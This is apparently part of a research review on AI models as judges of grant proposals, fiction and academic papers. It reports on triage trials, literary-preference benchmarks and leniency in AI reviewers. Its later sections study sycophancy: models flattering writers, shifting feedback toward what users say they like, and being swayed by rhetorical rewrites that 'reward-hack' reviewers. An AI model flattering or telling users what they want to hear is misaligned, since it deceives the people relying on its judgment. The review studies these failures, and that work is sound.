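If the programme funded about 30 proposals that year, 116 proposals flagged at random would have included about six of them. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a model as weak as Gemma would have flagged two or three. The foundation's models flagged one. This is encouraging, but the difference is too small to show that training on the foundation's past decisions helped.

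The lost proposal was unlike those that usually succeed in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that the models may flag unusual or innovative work because they only measure similarity to past proposals. The human reviewers are supposed to correct this, but they knew that nearly all the proposals they saw had been flagged, which may have encouraged them to agree with the models. In their quick check, they also wrongly rejected one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in, and it later won funding too.

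The foundation put the system into live use in 2023, when the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals and the reviewers reinstated 35. One of the 35 reached the interviews but did not win funding. Nobody can tell how many of the other 63 would have succeeded, because they never had a full review. At the time of the 2024 account, applicants could not appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, most of whom work for the foundation or its contractors, consider this a serious weakness.

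### Rejection without a human reader

CRANE (2026), a UK cybersecurity research network funded by UKRI, offered about £580,000 for short pilot projects of up to £50,000 each. In its call document, CRANE warned that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", and said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and panel members would decide the final ranking.

In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before anyone read them. CRANE agreed to review every application again after academics protested, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

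There is a case for automating such a call, since Thelwall and colleagues suggest that letting AI alone decide might be acceptable for small grants, where expert review could cost too much relative to the award. But CRANE's warning did not make clear that a proposal could be rejected without a human reading it, and CRANE cut a much larger share of proposals than "la Caixa" does. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate than Gemma 3 27B, but at Gemma's accuracy, cutting that share would lose about a third of the best proposals.

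### UKRI's reforms

UKRI wants to halve the time it takes to process grants by 2031, and introduced eight measures from October 2026. Several reduce the number of applications or spread the work without using AI. One limits applications to popular calls, often through a quota for each university. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that this moves selection work to universities, which may have less experience of it.

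Another measure is a triage trial in which UKRI staff may reject some applications without sending them to reviewers. UKRI plans to test AI first on past applications, comparing a model's conclusions with the decisions people made. It has promised to keep human judgment central to funding decisions.

No applicant can lose a grant when a model is tested on past applications, but the model could match past decisions by learning the panels' biases. UKRI could learn more by also running a model on a new call without letting its results affect decisions, as "la Caixa" did in 2022. Reviewers who hadn't seen the model's results would fully review every proposal, and UKRI could then count how many of the funded proposals the model would have rejected.

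## Judgments of literary quality

Fiction editors have even less to check their verdicts against than funders, who can at least look at a project's results. Nothing that happens after publication shows whether a story was good. Sales measure popularity, and publishers can reject a novel that a prize jury has honoured, as they did with *Steps*. Researchers therefore test a model's literary judgment by checking whether it chooses the writing that experts prefer. A model could do well on this test and badly at finding faults, or the reverse, because a story without plot holes may still be dull.

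### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

An early study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking to short stories. The original psychological test scores people on how many ideas they have and on how varied, original and detailed those ideas are. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 ways to measure the same four qualities in a story, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story has a meaning beneath its surface.

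Ten other experts then applied the questions to 48 stories, which averaged 1,400 words. The experts included professors of creative writing, literary agents and writers with a master's degree in the subject. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another twelve of similar length, based on one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* stories. Three experts read each story without knowing who wrote it.

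The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The three models then judged the stories using the same tests. For some of the questions, the table shows how well the experts agreed with one another and how well GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the experts.

| Question | Kappa among experts | Kappa between GPT-4 and the expert majority |
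|---|---|---|
| Original theme and content | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| More than one level of meaning | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Earned ending | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Convincing range of perspectives | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Free of clichés | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Coherence | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The experts agreed most about originality and hidden meaning, and least about coherence. One reason is that the *New Yorker* stories differed most from the AI stories in hidden meaning. They passed that test 89% of the time, while no model's stories passed it more than 11% of the time.

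The same contrast raises the agreement on whole stories. Experts' counts of the tests each story passed correlated at 0.69, but three-quarters of the stories were weak ones written by AI. The experts clearly agreed that *The New Yorker* publishes better fiction than the AI of 2023 could write, but they might have agreed much less about which of the twelve published stories was best.

GPT-3.5 and Claude were no better judges than GPT-4, with average kappas of 0.02 and −0.01. This is a poor result, since matching a majority of three experts should be easier than matching one. Random answers could explain it, but so could extreme leniency, because a model that said yes to nearly every question would also have a kappa near zero.

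### Choosing the better of two texts

Most later tests show a model two texts and ask which is better. This avoids the problem of leniency, because a model that rates everything highly still has to choose one. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the model's choice matches people's choice, and random guessing would score about 50%.

Three tests from 2025 use this method, but they differ in whose choices count as correct. They also compare general-purpose models with reward models, which researchers train on human preferences to score new texts.

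| Test | Texts | Whose choices count | General-purpose models | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Stories by people | Reddit users who vote | Up to 73% | 78% |
| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Texts by AI | Trained annotators | 46% to 69% | 82% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | Texts by people and AI | Mostly expert writers | Close to 50% | 74% |

None of the three uses the decisions of working editors.

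*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The stories average 550 words. In each pair, one story had at least 25% more votes than the other despite being posted later. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that a model could not do well by picking the longer story.

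Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the general-purpose models, at 73%. The stories date from 2023 onwards and its training data ran to late 2024, so it may have been trained on some of them. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. These are merits, but editors at a literary magazine might not rank them first.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models wrote the texts, and 11 annotators with eight hours of training scored them from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. The annotators had to pass a test in criticising creative texts, but they were not necessarily editors or published writers. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one.

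General-purpose models averaged 53.9% across English and Chinese, barely better than guessing. The 82% in the table is the score of one small reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Two similar models scored only 57% and 63% in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the higher score. In LitBench, training a reward model to write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

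Scores also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80% of English poems but only 35% of scripts. Each of these genres has 20 to 40 pairs, so chance could account for much of the difference. The collection also includes product manuals and advertisements, so the overall score is a loose measure of literary judgment.

### Newer models and the order of the texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. Each model was given every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time.

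| Model | Matched the annotators | Changed its choice with the order | Matched the annotators when its choice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |

If there were no ties, the last column can be calculated from the other two, because a model that changes its choice when the order changes is right in exactly one of the two orders. With 263 pairs, the overall scores could be off by about 6 points either way, so the ranking of the models is not reliable. But they all score well below the best reward model. These models are all weaker than the leading models of December 2026, for which no scores on this test are available.

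In most pairs, DeepSeek's choice depended on the order of the texts, but when it chose the same text in both orders, it was right about 72% of the time. Asking a model to compare two drafts twice, with the order reversed, and ignoring the answer if it changes can therefore make the comparison more reliable. This doesn't always help, since Kimi rarely changed its choice but still did little better than guessing at which text the annotators preferred.

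### Human prose against AI prose

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduced the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 pairs of texts, many of which match human writing with AI writing. Four of its five parts use expert judgments as the correct answers, and the fifth, about 41% of the pairs, uses crowd votes on chatbot replies. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 50% overall and did worst when they compared human writing with AI writing.

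In one example, a model compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with an AI version of the same scene, in which the narrator and her father eat in a smart restaurant where the staff look down on them. The AI version ends by explaining that this was the moment when social class became visible to her, an explanation that a literary editor would probably cut. The model preferred the AI version, praising its emotional depth and calling Ernaux too literal.

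*StoryAlign* (2026) reports the same weakness in a common method of scoring stories with AI. The method identified the preferred story in 94% of pairs when AI had written both, but in only 54% when a person had written one. Qwen made a similar mistake when it judged literature reviews. Two AI stories can also be hard to compare, as WritingPreferenceBench shows. Its pairs are probably harder because the researchers had already removed the texts with obvious errors.

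Models' preference for AI prose probably does not come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used very short stories to test part of the idea that post-training teaches models to like the bland prose they also learn to write. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges.

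Reward models can learn to do better. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. The best model scored 74% on the benchmark. In a separate trial, nine experienced writers compared new AI texts and agreed with the model's choice 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

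A reward model that learns from edits to AI drafts may mainly learn to recognise the habits of AI prose, such as clichés and needless explanation. Recognising them helps someone revise an AI draft and is often enough to tell a human text from an AI one, but it may not help an editor choose between two good stories written by people. Only 300 of the benchmark's pairs compare two human texts.

### Readers with and without literary training

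A model that predicts readers' votes well may still disagree with experts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two kinds of reader directly. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

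The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. Nobody knew which passage came from AI. The study reports its main results as odds ratios, which work out to these percentages:

| Readers chose the AI passage for | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality: trained writers | 27% | 58% |
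| Writing quality: general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Likeness to the author: trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Likeness to the author: general readers | 51% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, general readers and trained writers tended to prefer opposite passages. A model that always chose the AI passage would have agreed with general readers on quality 57% of the time, but with trained writers only 27%. A publisher that used such a model to screen submissions would reject much of what its editors might have liked.

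The trained writers also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. The general readers' slight preference for AI prose is therefore an average of widely varying tastes. Vote totals, such as those on Reddit, are more stable because they average over many people, but the average may closely match the tastes of only a few.

The experts' preferences also changed after fine-tuning, so they were not simply loyal to human authors. An AI detector flagged 97% of the first set of AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first set, the more confidently the detector flagged a passage, the less likely the experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The experts had apparently disliked a recognisable AI style. A reward model trained on their early choices might learn only to avoid that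 style, and would then have little basis for judging AI prose that lacked it.

This is good evidence that votes can't stand in for expert judgment when AI prose is involved. It is weaker evidence about pairs of human stories, like those in LitBench, where voters and experts might agree more often. The trained writers had also all come through similar programmes, and they were not working editors, who must consider what will sell.

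### Can criteria capture literary judgment?

If literary judgment can be written down as a list of criteria, a model could apply the list, and an author could see why a story failed. The Torrance test gives some support to the idea that it can be. Its eight designers independently proposed many of the same measures, and ten experts who had no part in writing the questions agreed fairly well on how many tests each story passed.

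Models can also agree with human raters on some criteria about as well as the raters agree with each other. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 stories on qualities such as whether events follow logically and whether the story is complete. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the median rating of three annotators, while a typical annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40. These are basic qualities, though, and a forgettable story can have all of them.

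The opposing argument is that good work often has merits that nobody thought to put in a rubric. The Torrance results fit this view as well. The *New Yorker* stories failed about two of the 14 tests on average, and the experts found no originality of form in 36% of their readings of these stories. Even so, the experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group 89% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their questions favour a certain kind of literary fiction. A story that stays with one character may lose a mark for its narrow perspective, even if it works because of that narrowness.

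A rubric can include originality as a criterion, as the Torrance test does, but the judge must still recognise originality in a form that may be unfamiliar. Experts agreed well on whether a story's theme was original, while GPT-4, given the same question and a detailed explanation of it, did no better than chance.

Chen and colleagues tested whether adding a rubric to the prompt helps newer models. The rubric raised average accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%. For creative writing, it changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for every model except GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 53% to 57%.

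#### Stated criteria and readers' votes

A rubric might fail because it is short or badly written. Spangher and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation when they compared models that use stated criteria with models that use the full text. Their data include stories from the Reddit forum that LitBench uses. One criterion for these stories was whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. They measured each model by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a popular story above an unpopular one.

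With 8 criteria the AUC was 0.61, and with 144 it was 0.67. The researchers estimate that further criteria would add almost nothing. The full-text model reached 0.79. Since guessing gives 0.5, the criteria captured about 57% of what the full-text model could predict:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

Some of the remaining 43% may have nothing to do with literary merit, because a full-text model can also learn irrelevant patterns. Spangher and colleagues estimate that removing all such patterns would lower the model's AUC to about 0.73. By the same formula, the criteria would then capture roughly 70% instead of 57%. The gap also remained with better prompts, stronger judges and separate criteria for each type of story.

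The two models also favoured different qualities across 7,236 AI-written stories. The criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full-text model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. In a set of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria model's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, in which the tension builds to a payoff. The full-text model's was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth.

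When two people examined texts that the full-text model rated much higher than the criteria model did, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Editors use all of these terms, so the merits the criteria model missed can be put into words. But it seems hard to write down how to tell a twist that works from one that doesn't.

The gap between the full-text model and the criteria-based model was largest for popular votes. For expert best-of lists of creative writing, the full-text model did no better. This may be because the criteria capture expert taste, or because neither model could predict the experts' choices. Selections by experts were often among the hardest to predict, so the result doesn't show that a rubric can replace an editor.

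#### Explaining a criterion to another model

In a second paper from October 2026, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues tested 1,270 criteria one at a time, from fields including fiction, humour and peer review. For each criterion, one model labels texts according to a written rule, and a second model tries to infer the rule from the texts and labels alone. The researchers then apply both versions of the rule to new texts and measure how well the labels agree.

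The 14 main models could already convey 321 of the criteria this way, often ones about local features such as how a story ends. On another 884, including the coherence of an invented world, larger models did better and the improvement had not levelled off. Performance plateaued below the study's threshold for success on only 65, and even the much stronger GPT-5.6 did not get past that plateau. Many of the 65 depend on knowing a particular group of people well enough to recognize things like its in-jokes, and few concern fiction.

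The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those. A criterion can therefore be clear to people but hard for a model to convey. Showing the models examples rarely helped.

This is encouraging for rubrics in fiction, since most individual criteria can be put into words a model can use, or may soon be. However, the forecast for the 884 depends on a trend continuing, and the method measures whether two models interpret a rule the same way, so it would miss a mistaken idea of subtext that both share. The earlier result on Reddit stories also still stands, because a model can interpret all 144 criteria correctly and still fail to identify which matter most in a particular story.

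## Praise, leniency and excessive harshness

People use the term "positivity bias" for several separate faults. A chatbot may give a dull story 9 out of 10, praise its dialogue as electric, or judge it more favorably once the writer mentions having written it.

Comparing a model's scores with those of experts shows whether the model's are inflated. Undeserved praise is a favourable claim that isn't true of the text, as when a model calls a story with a missing sentence perfect, so finding it requires reading the text. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and testing for it requires keeping the text the same while changing what the user seems to want. A model that gives every paper an 8 is lenient but not sycophantic, because its score doesn't depend on what the user wants. Sycophancy can also make a model too harsh, as when it criticises a good poem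 because the user dislikes it.

### How training can teach a model to flatter

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses a ChatGPT response that called a piece of writing "stunning" and "beautifully restrained". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes flattery as an apparent side effect of training on human preferences, which works in three steps:

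1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. When two critiques of a story seem equally good, some of these raters will pick the kinder one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give high scores to the kind of answer people chose. It has no record of their reasons, so kindness can earn points as well as accuracy.
3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

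The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the kinder of two equally good critiques 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical treatment, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2

Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a kind critique by e^(gap/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to write kind and blunt critiques equally often would now write kind ones 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and raters also reward other qualities.

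Raters' preference for agreement seems weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three collections of human choices between AI answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

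Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' general preference for flattery is too simple an explanation. But they acknowledge that rewarding agreement with users who are right may teach a model to agree more broadly, and the calculation above shows that a weak preference can still matter. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

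Sycophancy can also come from the AI judges that companies sometimes use in place of human raters, because instructions to reward supportiveness or empathy can lead a judge to reward agreement. When the researchers trained a small Llama model with such instructions, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than with instructions that played those values down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers a writer's tastes might therefore give softer criticism, though only some of the test questions concerned users' own work.

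### When the user likes the text or wrote it

Sharma and colleagues introduced a test of sycophantic feedback in 2023. They asked models to comment on the same arguments, mathematical solutions and poems with and without a remark from the user, such as that they really liked the text or had written it. Any consistent change in the feedback therefore came from the remark.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini. They also tried instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement and to judge claims on their merits. GPT-4o compared the feedback given with and without each remark. The table shows how often the feedback with the remark was more positive, excluding ties, so 50% means no overall effect.

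| User's remark | No special instructions | Told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The effect was still strong three years after the original test. The instructions greatly reduced the response to a user's enthusiasm, but they hardly helped when the user disliked the text. Even the objective version then gave more negative feedback in 93% of the comparisons that weren't ties. An author who wants an independent opinion would do better not to give their own first, whether good or bad. Disowning the text made little difference, so pretending a stranger wrote it seems no better than not mentioning the author.

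These percentages show how often the feedback changed direction but not by how much. A model might add a friendly sentence about the user's poem and make the same criticisms. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite human replies to people asking for a judgment on their behaviour, making the replies more open and considerate without changing the verdict. The rewritten replies scored substantially higher on common measures of sycophancy, even when they still told the person that they were in the wrong. A tactful editor could therefore score as sycophantic on such measures without softening any criticism.

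Naveed and Fain also tested whether sycophancy makes feedback less useful. They had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from GPT-5.4-mini. Each person got the ordinary model, the objective version or one of two versions instructed to be agreeable. Scores from an AI grader rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 5-point scale after revision, and final quality did not differ significantly between the versions. This is mildly reassuring, but a short complaint has few faults for an overly kind critic to leave out, so a novel with an unworkable plot would be a harder test.

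In a separate study, 200 people discussed political and social questions with the same four versions. They found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy than the ordinary model, and rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41. It isn't clear whether they disliked its disagreement or its manner. Either way, training a model on such ratings would make it less objective.

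### How generous are the ratings?

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared human reviews of 1,000 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences with 11,000 reviews by five models. They conclude that AI ratings are higher, less varied and more confident than human ones, but the results for individual models are more mixed. The table covers the longer of their two main prompts, with average ratings calculated from the published distributions. Its counts of strengths and weaknesses are for 2025 papers only.

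| Reviewer | Average rating (1–10) | Reviews with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 | Strengths per review | Weaknesses per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.4 | 58% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 97% | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 | 100% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.5 | 83% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 99% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.8 | 96% | 6.1 | 6.9 |

Three of the models were clearly lenient, but GPT-5 and OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, were close to the human average. Adding GPT-5's ratings to the human panel slightly raised agreement, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 to 0.36 at ICLR. GPT-5's training data may have included many of the human reviews, which were public before its training ended, but the result was almost the same for ICLR's 2025 papers, whose reviews appeared later.

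Overconfidence was more widespread. Human reviewers rated their own confidence at 3 or lower in 42% of reviews, while GPT-5 did so in 3%. An editor who gives more weight to confident reviewers would give too much weight to the models' reviews.

The prompt also had a large effect on the ratings. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek gave 93% of papers an 8 and Qwen gave 88% an 8 or a 9, so these ratings contained almost no information about individual papers.

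Every model also listed more strengths than the human reviewers did, but nobody checked whether the extra strengths were real. There is some reason to doubt them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that when models received only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. When the models also received the figures, they gave higher scores but found fewer planted errors.

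Models appear to inflate scores most for the weakest papers. Qin and colleagues grouped ICLR papers by their average human score and compared those averages with scores from GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models scored the lowest group 2.4 to 3.2 points above the human average and the middle group 1.2 to 1.7 points above it. Part of this pattern comes from grouping papers by human score, because some papers land in the lowest group after happening to get harsh reviewers, and any new reviewer would tend to score them higher.

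Leniency also appears outside computer science. In a 2026 study in the journal *New Biotechnology*, Li, Zhao and Sun tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus on 763 biotechnology preprints (papers posted before journal publication), 398 of which had public reviews. The models made substantive comments, especially on experimental design and statistics, but were more lenient overall than human reviewers. They were also less likely to question a paper's positioning or ask for more citations.

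The researchers also supplied 12 of their own grant proposals. AI scores clustered between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a human average of 2.5. This gap is wide for such a short scale, and wider than the gap for Gemma 3 27B on UK proposals. However, 12 proposals from one group are too few to estimate how large the bias usually is.

### Famous institutions and confident prose

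Human reviewers may favour authors from famous institutions. Two studies from 2026 found no such effect in AI reviewers, although the models in both judged papers poorly.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues tested five small or medium-sized open models on 200 published papers about organ transplantation, 50 from each quarter of the journal rankings. The models predicted which quarter each paper's journal belonged to. The researchers gave them every paper in three versions, one with no affiliation, one listing the National Institutes of Health, and one listing the Walter Reed Army Institute, which they chose as a less prestigious name.

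The study's tests found no significant effect for any of the models, although the abstract describes two of them as substantially biased. Qwen 2.5 came closest to a significant effect. It placed 71 papers in the top half of journals when they carried the NIH's name and 61 when they carried Walter Reed's, a difference chance could easily produce.

However, the models picked the right quartile only 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were within one quartile of the right answer 76% to 84% of the time, but always choosing the second quartile would score 75%. The models may have ignored prestige because they could barely distinguish the papers.

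The same problem affects *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which assigned ICLR papers affiliations with either highly ranked universities or invented, modest-sounding ones. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 with the highly ranked universities and 7.38 with the invented ones, but it also scored accepted and rejected papers similarly. Shen and colleagues cite an older test in which prestigious affiliations raised GPT-3.5's acceptance rate for abstracts by 1.7 points, compared with 12.5 points in an earlier study of human reviewers. A convincing test would use a model that can rank papers about as well as a human reviewer.

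AI reviewers respond more clearly to how authors present their work. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two models to rewrite 120 ICLR submissions while preserving the methods and findings. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the originals and the rewrites. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two rewriters. The table shows the average score changes on a 10-point scale.

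| What the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate version | More cautious or simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancier words barely changed the models' scores, but cautious wording lowered them. An author who admits that a result may hold only for the cases tested, which is good scientific practice, could lose about a third of a point. One weakness of the experiment is that the rewriters could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, so some rewrites may have altered the substance. Another is that no human reviewers scored the rewrites, and people may be just as easily swayed by wording.

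A single rewrite is also hard to judge by its score. Papers that an AI reviewer first scored low tended to score higher after almost any rewrite, and those it first scored high tended to score lower. Chance variation in the first scores would produce this pattern even if the rewrites didn't change the papers' quality.

### Generous scores with petty complaints

Many people who read AI reviews complain of harshness. The 45 scientists who checked criticisms in Kim's study often objected to excessive demands, and respondents at AAAI thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. This seems to contradict the evidence of leniency, but a single review can have both faults. Take an invented study in which 40 retired people chose whether to join a walking group, and the walkers later did better on a memory test. An AI reviewer might write:

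> Rating: 8 (accept). This rigorous and timely study makes a compelling case that walking improves memory. Weaknesses: (1) The abstract does not name the statistical software. (2) The labels in Figure 2 are small. (3) The authors should discuss cycling and swimming. (4) All participants spoke English. (5) Reference 14 lacks page numbers. (6) A larger sample would strengthen the results.

An expert might give the paper a 3 and make one criticism, that the study can't show that walking helped because the participants chose their own group and the walkers may have been healthier to begin with. The AI misjudges the severity of problems, so its review is too generous about the conclusion and too demanding about the details.

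A review form with a space for weaknesses prompts a model to list some, but the score doesn't have to reflect them, so a model can list many weaknesses and still give a high rating. In the PRAIB results, GPT-5 listed nearly twice as many weaknesses as a human reviewer but gave about the same average rating. Qwen listed about a quarter more weaknesses than humans did, and its ratings were 1.4 points higher than theirs.

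A count can't show how many of those weaknesses were trivial. GPT-5's long lists may also have been useful, since Żurawicki and colleagues report that they covered 93% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised. That figure is so far above the coverage in Kim's study that Żurawicki and colleagues probably used a much looser rule for matching AI points to human ones. No large study has yet measured how strongly AI reviewers press minor points compared with human reviewers of the same manuscripts.

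### What stricter prompts change

Asking a model to be strict reliably lowers its scores. In the rhetoric experiment, the strict prompt demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it affected the science. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the models did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. Rewrites that emphasised favourable results gained 0.38 points under the strict prompt, compared with 0.20 under the ordinary one.

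A stricter tone doesn't seem to improve the ranking of papers either. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of prompts, simply asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to be critical lowered its average score by about 0.6 points but hardly changed its rank correlation with human scores.

Detailed guidelines can bring AI scores closer to human reviewers' scores. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open models score 1,500 ICLR papers with or without a conference's official reviewer guidelines. NeurIPS's guidelines helped most, reducing the root-mean-square error from 3.1–3.9 points to 2.1–2.7. Most of this benefit disappeared when ChatGPT rewrote the same guidelines as a list of instructions, so the wording mattered as well as the criteria.

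A rigid checklist made the scores less accurate. The researchers had a model extract typical merits and faults from human reviews, then told the AI reviewers to add a point for each merit and subtract one for each fault. The error was 3.9 to 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 to 3.7 when the models had the same list but chose their own scores. Counting gives a minor fault the same weight as a fatal one, which is the mistake in the invented review.

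Even the best of these results, an error of 2.1 points, is poor. Giving every paper the average human score would have produced an error of about 1.25 points if scores were spread about as widely as in the ICLR 2026 sample. The study reports no rank correlations, so the guidelines may have lowered the scores without helping the models recognise better papers.

Telling a model what to check works better than telling it to be severe. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* planted 145 errors in 55 papers, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted a table. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large found 12.1% of the errors. They found 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the claims about figures with the images. The study does not report how many false alarms the more specific prompt produced.

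## Generic comments and the loss of variety in writing

People who say AI makes writing generic may mean any of three things. An AI reviewer may make the same comments on different manuscripts, as ChatGPT did with successive drafts of *The Ninch*. Several AI reviewers may make the same comments on one manuscript. Or texts by different authors may become more alike after the authors revise them with AI, which researchers call homogenisation.

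Evidence that an AI editor's comments are generic doesn't establish that they make writing less varied, or vice versa. The editor could give every novelist detailed, individual advice that pushed all of them towards the same kind of book. It could also give everyone the same vague advice, which wouldn't make their books more alike if they all ignored it.

### Repeated phrases and distances between texts

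A simple test for generic comments is to count repeated phrases. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* counted them in AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and GPT's most common phrase appeared in 13.3%. No phrase in the human reviews appeared in even 1% of papers.

This comparison is a little unfair because many people wrote the human reviews, and one person reviewing 60 papers would also repeat favourite phrases. A stock opening can also introduce a precise question. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments were specific to each paper.

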